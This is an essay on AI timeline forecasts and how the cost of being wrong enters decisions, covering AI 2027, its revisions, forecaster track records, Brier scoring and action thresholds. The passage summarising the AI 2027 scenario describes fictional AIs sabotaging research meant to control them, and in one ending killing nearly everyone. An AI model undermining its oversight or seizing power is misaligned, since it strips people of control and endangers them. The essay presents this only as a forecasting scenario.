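# The costs of a false belief about AI timelines, and how they should count in decisions

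## What AI timeline forecasts say and how they have fared

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People have made such forecasts for decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. At the time, little outside the field depended on such forecasts. People now choose careers, plan their savings and draft laws with a date for transformative AI in mind, and those dates can be decades apart.

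Some of that spread comes from people forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the time until a system with certain abilities exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. Even forecasts of when a system will have certain abilities depend on how those abilities are defined. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced a median date of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

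Much of the recent argument uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. An "automated coder" could replace the whole coding staff of an AI company. A "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the research staff as well. A "top-expert-dominating AI" would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. People with short timelines put most of the probability on the next few years, while those with long timelines put it a decade or more away.

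Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It could take only months or a few years, because AI that does AI research produces better AI, which does the research faster. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing an idea takes computing power that extra researchers, human or artificial, do not supply. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. Timelines and takeoff are separate questions, so a person can expect human-level AI soon and a slow takeoff afterwards.

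### Probabilities, medians and stories

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a translator has a credence of 0.3 that AI will take over most translation work within three years, and is considering a £2,000 retraining course. If AI does take over the work, the new skill will bring in an extra £10,000, a gain of £8,000 after the fee. If it doesn't, the skill will bring in nothing extra, and the translator will have lost £2,000. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the course is worth 0.3 × £8,000 + 0.7 × (−£2,000) = £1,000. With a credence of 0.1, it is worth −£1,000. The translator with the higher credence therefore has good reason to take the course, even while thinking it will probably bring in nothing extra.

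A careful timeline therefore spreads probability over many dates. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and leave the other 43% for later years or never. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030. Forecasts about AI usually have this lopsided shape because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but might arrive very late. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Eli Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

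A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and each added detail makes the whole less probable. But a scenario built from the most likely outcome for each month would also mislead. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that if every month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will write a story in which nothing extraordinary happens. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three.

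### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable.

In the story, AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they are making AI software progress 50% faster than humans alone would. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading model. The feedback loop then begins, leading from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, someone leaks the warnings to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing,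 and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. The other ending has them pause for a few months and successfully switch to a safer design. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on a few months being enough, but could not make one seem realistic.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. That was the year the authors thought most likely, or close to it, but their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives their medians when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, for AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and moved to 2028 while the team was writing.

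AI 2027 came with a numerical forecasting model. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who had gone through the code published a long technical critique of it. The model relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. AI 2027 gave about 40% of the weight to a version of the forecast in which each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months.

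The trouble is in the arithmetic. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the sum of that endless series is finite: 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Written out, with H₀ as the starting horizon, T₀ as the first doubling time and α as the 10% reduction, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α. That time does not depend on the starting horizon H₀, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond's worth of work in 2025 would still reach any given horizon within the same 45 months. When another reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was in 2035.

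The critic's other main complaint was that the authors had hardly checked the model against the past. When run backwards, its equation for how much AI speeds up AI research implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's authors had put the speed-up from AI at 3% to 30%. There were also only eleven data points, and the critic fitted two different three-parameter curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

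The authors agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not resemble a typical run of the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and accepted that a component based on a research benchmark fitted badly with the rest of the model. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

As criticism of a derivation this seems to me*—*no softer word fits*—*decisive.

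A forecast's date can turn out to be right even if the forecast was poorly supported. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had drawn by mistake.

### The revisions

The authors have often moved their dates, both earlier and later. The table gives their medians, except in the last row, for which they published only a joint statement that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

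| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

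The group had been moving its forecasts to later dates, and in December 2025 it replaced its model. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the shift came from rethinking how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less came from events in the world. Newspapers reported that the forecasters had backed down from 2027. Several newspapers compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

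Four months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It cited a faster trend in METR's measurements, new models that kept to that trend, and Kokotajlo's impression of one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, and that impression led him to lower the figure to one year. The group also compared its own scenario with what had happened since. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

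The largest shift in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Lifland had thought there was an even chance that even an automated coder, an easier milestone, would take until 2030.

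### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The main cause of that jump was a document published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR staff examine internal data and interview employees for eleven weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

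METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

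Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes roughly ten times the research labour, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power for training. If only software has sped up, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour. The requirement keeps rising because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

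Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists weaknesses in the estimate. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded METR's researchers.

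The forecasters' revision depends on the middle of that range. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Under their August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. With a ratio of 1.1, they would have had little to revise. Mowshowitz thinks the change went in the right direction but still puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below even. He adds that when progress speeds up further progress, small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

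### Who was wrong, and in which direction

The milestones are still in the future, so nobody can score forecasts of them yet. But forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and specific feats have come due. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared eighteen months of these forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

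Most people had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd, whose forecast was bolder than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

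The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. A mathematician working with Claude solved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

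Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he sees none.

These misses are less independent than their number suggests. Todd traces many of his own to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasts that assumed a rate between the old and new trends were all too low. If the trend had broken, they would all have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also discusses cases where forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo give one example,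 a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on a standard software-engineering benchmark by the end of that year, when the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI also points out that people can expect quick gains on benchmarks and still hold long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks track the abilities that matter.

### The sceptics' case

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) builds on a doubt of that sort. He is sceptical that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly yield superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. But he distinguishes his scepticism from the kind that dismisses current systems as fancy autocomplete or announces every year that progress is about to stop. He accepts the record on capabilities, noting that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance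 of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025. He also cites METR's finding and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026.

Williams disputes the predicted speed and scale of AI's impact. He begins with priors, meaning what one should expect before looking at the particular evidence. Believers in rapid self-improvement expect the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and events of that size are rare, so the evidence has to be very strong. He thinks it more likely that self-improvement will be slower than they expect, that superhuman AI will be uneven and less powerful, and that society will change gradually.

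A prior like that should be used with care, since in mathematics in 2024 it would have favoured the researchers who said 2054. But solving a hard problem is different from reorganising an economy, and the small economic effects in Todd's review fit Williams's view at least as well as they fit a rapid takeoff. Someone who expects a rapid takeoff can reply that they fit both, since in *AI 2027* too most of the upheaval comes after research has been automated. Because both sides expect much the same economy in 2026, that year's economic data cannot settle the disagreement.

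Any of these forecasts may be wrong, either too early or too late. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, that sceptics must therefore allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Lifland and his colleagues call their November analysis preliminary, and they have moved their dates by years in each direction since the scenario came out. Someone who planned around their January 2026 dates would have made very different plans from someone who planned around their November dates, and at least one of those plans will turn out to rest on a mistake.

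## What it means for a timeline belief to be wrong

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.2 that a rapid takeoff will happen by the end of 2028. When the year ends, she has seen no takeoff, and a colleague tells her that her belief was false. He could mean that she treated something untrue as settled, or that her credence was far from what the evidence supported. He could also mean that she had no good evidence and could have been right only by luck, or that nobody could tell what she was forecasting. A person can commit any one of these faults without the others.

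Believing a claim outright means taking it as settled. Ruth never took it as settled that takeoff would come, since she thought it four times as likely that it wouldn't. If she had told her friends that takeoff was certain to arrive by 2028, she would have held a false belief. Anyone who was sure in 2024 that no AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 held a false belief.

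Whether 0.2 was a reasonable credence depends on what Ruth knew when she held it. If her evidence supported about 0.2, she made no mistake, and that would still be true if takeoff had come. If her evidence supported 0.02, her credence was too high. If it supported 0.6, her credence was too low, even though the year passed without takeoff.

Ruth's brother was sure there would be no takeoff by 2028 because he thinks computers can only do what programmers tell them. He was right by luck, since he would have said the same thing a month before a takeoff. Ruth could have been lucky too. If she picked up 0.2 from a podcast, and a careful review of the evidence would have produced the same number, she still had poor grounds for it. The 2025 model behind *AI 2027* may also have been accurate by luck, since its accelerating curve had weak support but measured progress has stayed close to its central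 forecast.

It may also be unclear whether Ruth was forecasting that takeoff would start by the end of 2028 or that it would finish by then. Suppose that by that date AI does nearly all the research at two companies, and their models improve four times as fast as in 2024, but shops and hospitals run much as before. Ruth and an employee of one of those companies may agree on every fact, yet Ruth sees no takeoff while the employee thinks it is half over.

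Researchers have already had a dispute like this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has. In 2023 a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

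One way to settle whether a timeline belief was wrong is to choose a test beforehand. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) provides one, a set of tasks based on the abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as reasoning and memory. It also warns that its overall score could mislead, and that it measures human-level ability, not economic value. Even a precise forecast of when AI will reach human level on the test therefore might not help a translator predict when work will run out.

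### How much a quiet year counts against a forecaster

Ruth's colleague could fairly say that a quiet 2028 is some evidence against her way of forecasting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount. Compare her with Max, who gave takeoff by the end of 2028 a 90% chance. Suppose a listener began by thinking that one of the two had a sound method, and that it was equally likely to be either. Max had given a quiet 2028 a probability of 0.1 and Ruth had given it 0.8, so the listener's credence in Max's method should now be

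(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11.

Max's standing falls from 50% to 11%. The quiet year does less to separate Ruth from Ines, a sceptic who gave takeoff a 2% chance, because Ines's probability for a quiet year was 0.98 and Ruth's was 0.8. A listener who began undecided between them should now favour Ines only slightly, by 55% to 45%. If takeoff had come, the listener should have favoured Ruth by 91% to 9%. A confident sceptic therefore gains a little credit in each quiet year but can lose nearly all of it if takeoff comes.

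Repeated failures are stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single failure. If Ruth gives five unrelated events a 20% chance each and none of them happens, the results favour someone who gave each of them 2% by nearly three to one. But if five forecasts of takeoff all make the same assumption about how AI speeds up research, their failures are related and together may provide little more evidence than one.

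Forecasters should also update their own dates when a year passes without the milestone they predicted. The hypothetical forecaster discussed earlier gave a milestone a 35% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028 and a 12% chance of arriving in 2029. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster must remove those 35 percentage points and scale the remaining 65 up to 100. The chance for 2029 rises from 12% to 12/65, or about 18%, and the median moves from 2030 to some later year. This delay follows from the arithmetic, though critics often treat a postponed date as an evasion. The arithmetic does assume that the original spread of dates was sound, and the years without the milestone are some evidence that it wasn't. A forecaster who keeps raising the chance for next year should therefore also question the method behind the forecast.

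### Scoring a probability

Weather forecasters had to deal with this problem long before AI forecasters did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they announced something other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. For a single yes-or-no event it is usually written

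(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the quiet 2028, Ruth scores 0.2² = 0.04 and Max scores 0.9² = 0.81.

The Brier score is strictly proper. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term, this means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold, and only by reporting that. The proof takes a few lines, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set it out. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

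q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. So only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, and any other report raises it by exactly (p − q)².

Suppose Ruth's evidence does support 0.2. If she says 0.05 because she is afraid of looking foolish, her expected penalty rises by 0.15² = 0.0225. If she says 0.5 because it would be terrible to be caught unprepared, it rises by 0.3² = 0.09. People describe both adjustments as playing safe, but both make her less accurate. The danger may be a good reason to prepare for a 20% chance, but it doesn't raise that chance to 50%. Small errors matter little, though, since being off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty.

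The score rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, but it also rewards distinguishing occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't. Brier gives ten actual forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Those forecasts would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which doubles the figures by counting rain and no rain separately. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they better separated the wet occasions from the dry ones.

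A proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score, but a single result can still reward the wrong report. If Ruth had shaded her reported credence down to 0.05, she would have scored 0.0025 for the quiet 2028 instead of 0.04, and would have looked like a better forecaster. Only many forecasts can correct for this. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts to reliably detect an average advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market, which is about how much Ruth's shading would worsen her score on average. Takeoff will provide at most one result.

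Which forecasts people check also matters. After a financial crash, they look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that checking forecasts only after extreme events discredits even the most skilful forecasters when the events are hard to predict. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their warnings unless the catastrophe comes. Someone who collects only failed predictions of takeoff makes the opposite selection, which rewards whoever was most dismissive. The 2023 paper recommends grouping forecasts by their stated probability, whatever happened afterwards. For Ruth, that means gathering every prediction she gave about 20% and checking whether about a fifth came true.

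### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Suppose Ruth also left a secure job to work on AI safety because of her forecast. Her friends will judge that decision knowing how 2028 went. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched medical cases,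 success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, but those seven had still given better ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated gambling 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

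Two of the other experiments again used medical decisions. In one, 41 people also rated the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. A bad outcome made the arguments against a decision seem more important, but only for some decisions, so this only partly explained the bias. In the other, Baron and Hershey told 29 people that the physician did not perform the operation and that there was nothing more to find out. They counted only the ratings of people who said outcomes shouldn't matter, and the bias remained. The bias also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

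In the last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one result, so nobody could compare a success with a matching failure. A fellow student drew cards for both of them, and a red card won them $20 each. In one version, the fellow student first drew from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards. But participants put more trust in a student who had switched after a win. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them and one became less willing, whereas when both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

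The best-known of these experiments had a small sample of 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

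Ruth can't dismiss every criticism as outcome bias. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when it reveals something about chances that nobody knew beforehand. In the bypass case everyone knew the risk was 8%, but nobody knows the true chance of takeoff by a given year. AI is therefore more like the mystery deck, and if 2028 passes without takeoff, that is some evidence about the chance. Ruth's friends should think slightly less of her forecasting, by about as much as Bayes' rule allows, and only a larger drop would be outcome bias.

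Philosophers have a standard example of a reasonable decision that is certain not to be the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes it from a 1991 article by Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. The encyclopedia gives a complete cure a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

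If B turns out to be the cure, B would have been the best choice, but A was still the reasonable one. Similarly, an AI plan that is second best whether or not takeoff comes soon may be the right one for someone who can't tell which will happen. In hindsight, anyone will be able to name a better plan, but that alone doesn't show that the person chose badly.

Some philosophers disagree. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reports that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best. Mason grants that people sometimes use "right" in that sense, especially when they want to learn from a mistake. But she argues that rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, rather than on what the person actually believes, since those beliefs could be crazy.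 By her standard, to defend giving up his pension, Max would have to show both that it made sense at a credence of 90% and that this credence was reasonable.

### The fault a person can guard against

Ruth cannot make sure in advance that 2028 will go as she expects. But she can check whether her credence is far from what her evidence supports, because she can get everything she needs for that before the year begins. She should first write down what would count as takeoff and by what date, since no evidence can support a definite probability for an event she hasn't specified. Then she can list her reasons, to see whether she has any beyond the podcast, and ask whether she would accept evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion.

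This won't give her an exact number. Mason admits that her standard can't always guide people, since someone with poor judgement may be unable to work out what a reasonable person would believe. Even well-informed forecasters disagree about AI by tens of percentage points. But under the (p − q)² rule, small errors matter little. If the evidence supports 0.2, a credence of 0.25 reduces expected accuracy by only 0.0025, while Max's 0.9 reduces it by 0.49, nearly two hundred times as much.

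## How the cost of error enters a decision

Even a well-founded credence doesn't tell Ruth whether to leave her job. She also needs to know what she would gain or lose by leaving, both if takeoff comes by the end of 2028 and if it doesn't. Standard decision theory treats the two separately, so the evidence determines the credence, and the costs of being wrong go into the payoffs of the options.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, quotes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. He multiplies the good he would get from going in fine weather and in rain by the probability of each, then compares the total with the good of staying at home. If the train fare doubles, a wasted trip costs him more, so he should need a higher chance of fine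 weather before he goes. But the fare doesn't affect the weather, so his probability of rain shouldn't change.

The statistician Leonard Savage formalized this separation in 1954. He proved that people whose preferences meet certain coherence conditions choose as if they were maximizing expected value, using one set of probabilities for the state of the world and a separate scale for how good the outcomes are. The theorem doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. The practical reason to base them on the evidence is that acting on any others can be expected to lead to worse outcomes.

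### The action threshold

Suppose Nadia, a bookkeeper, is renewing the lease on her office. If AI takes over her work by the end of 2028, she will have to close the business and will still owe £5,000 in rent. The landlord will charge £1,000 to add a break clause that would free her from that debt. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.30 that AI will take over her work by then. In thousands of pounds, the precaution costs C = 1 and would prevent a loss of L = 5.

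| | AI takes over her work by the end of 2028 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the clause | C | C |
| Don't buy it | L | 0 |

If p is her credence, buying costs C whatever happens, and not buying has an expected cost of pL. Buying is better when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/L.

This ratio, here 0.20, is her action threshold, the credence above which a precaution is worth its cost. If her credence is 0.30, she should buy the clause, because it costs £1,000 and going without it has an expected cost of £1,500.

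Weather forecasters have used this rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios of C to L from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council that gritted only when ice was more likely than not would leave the roads untreated on many nights when it should have gritted them. Thresholds also differ between people who accept the same forecast. If Nadia's neighbour would owe only £2,000, the threshold for the same £1,000 clause would be 0.50, and the neighbour should turn it down.

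Some precautions cost more when the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose the landlord also wants a further payment, F, if Nadia buys the clause and is still in the building in 2029. She will pay it only if AI hasn't taken over her work. The expected cost of buying is now C + (1 − p)F, so buying is better when

C + (1 − p)F < pL, or p > (C + F)/(L + F).

| Extra payment F | Threshold | Expected cost of buying at 0.30 | Expected cost of not buying | Better choice |
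|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.20 | £1,000 | £1,500 | buy |
| £500 | 0.27 | £1,350 | £1,500 | buy |
| £1,000 | 0.33 | £1,700 | £1,500 | don't buy |

In decision theory, regret is how much worse an option turned out than the best option would have. After a false alarm, Nadia has lost C + F when she could have lost nothing. After a miss, she has lost L when she could have lost C, so her regret is L − C. The two regrets add up to L + F, and the threshold is the false alarm's share of that total, (C + F)/(L + F). *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) puts choices between two options into this general form. If the regrets are equal, the threshold is 0.50. So anyone who refuses to prepare for early AI until it is more likely than not treats a false alarm as at least as bad as a miss.

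Costs that come only with a miss lower the threshold instead. If closing without a break clause would also cost Nadia £1,000 in legal fees, L rises to 6. With F = 1, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 2/7, or about 0.29, and she should buy after all.

When a warning goes to other people, the cost of a false alarm can depend on how often false alarms occur. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use the example of Aesop's shepherd boy. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work worth $10 each, and it could save three sheep worth $600 in total. Since $60 is 10% of $600, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although as many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

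Roulston and Smith then suppose that the villagers heed a smaller share of warnings if the boy warns on weaker evidence. In their simplest version, every probability of a wolf from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, and the share of warnings the villagers heed equals the boy's threshold, t. If the effort of running up the hill is negligible compared with the value of the sheep, the expected saving is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. A boy who thinks there is a 30% chance of a wolf should now keep quiet without lowering his estimate.

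### Counting the cost twice

Suppose the landlord wants no extra payment, so F is zero. Nadia knows that people have wasted money on forecasts that proved wrong, and to be careful she lowers her credence from 0.30 to 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so she turns the clause down. On her evidence, going without it costs an expected £1,500 instead of £1,000, so lowering her credence has raised her expected cost by £500.

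She had already counted the money she might waste when she put the £1,000 fee into the table. Without the fee, the threshold would have been zero. She counted the same cost again when she lowered her credence. If F were £500, she would count that cost twice too, first by raising the threshold to 0.27 and then by lowering her credence. She would lose £150 as a result.

People who fear a miss can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose Nadia's evidence supported a credence of 0.15, but she raised it to 0.30 because the possible £5,000 loss frightened her. She would then pay £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of £750. The table already includes the £5,000, so counting it again in her credence would leave her £250 worse off on average.

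A shaded credence sometimes leads to the right act by accident. If Nadia forgets about an F of £1,000 and marks her credence down to 0.15, she rightly turns the clause down. But she would also turn it down if F were £500, when she should buy it. She will also use the same credence when she plans her pension and advises her daughter about careers. A false alarm would do a different amount of harm in each case, so no single adjustment could suit them all.

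Nadia may still lower her credence if she learns that the forecasters she relied on have a poor record. Their record, unlike the size of her landlord's fee, is evidence about how likely their forecast is to come true.

### The price of a wrong credence

Nadia's shading cost her £500 because her threshold lay between 0.15 and 0.30. If her threshold had been 0.10 or 0.40, the shading would have cost her nothing. But people use a timeline for many decisions, including some they don't yet foresee, so it helps to know what a wrong credence costs on average.

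Take a large number of decisions with the same loss L and no extra cost for a false alarm. Call the ratio of C to L in each decision c, and suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The evidence supports a credence of q, but the person acts on a lower number, p. When c is below p, she takes the precaution, and when c is above q, she declines it, and she is right both times. She goes wrong only when c lies between p and q. She then declines a precaution that costs cL when the expected loss is qL, and her mistake costs (q − c)L. As a share of L, the average over all the decisions is

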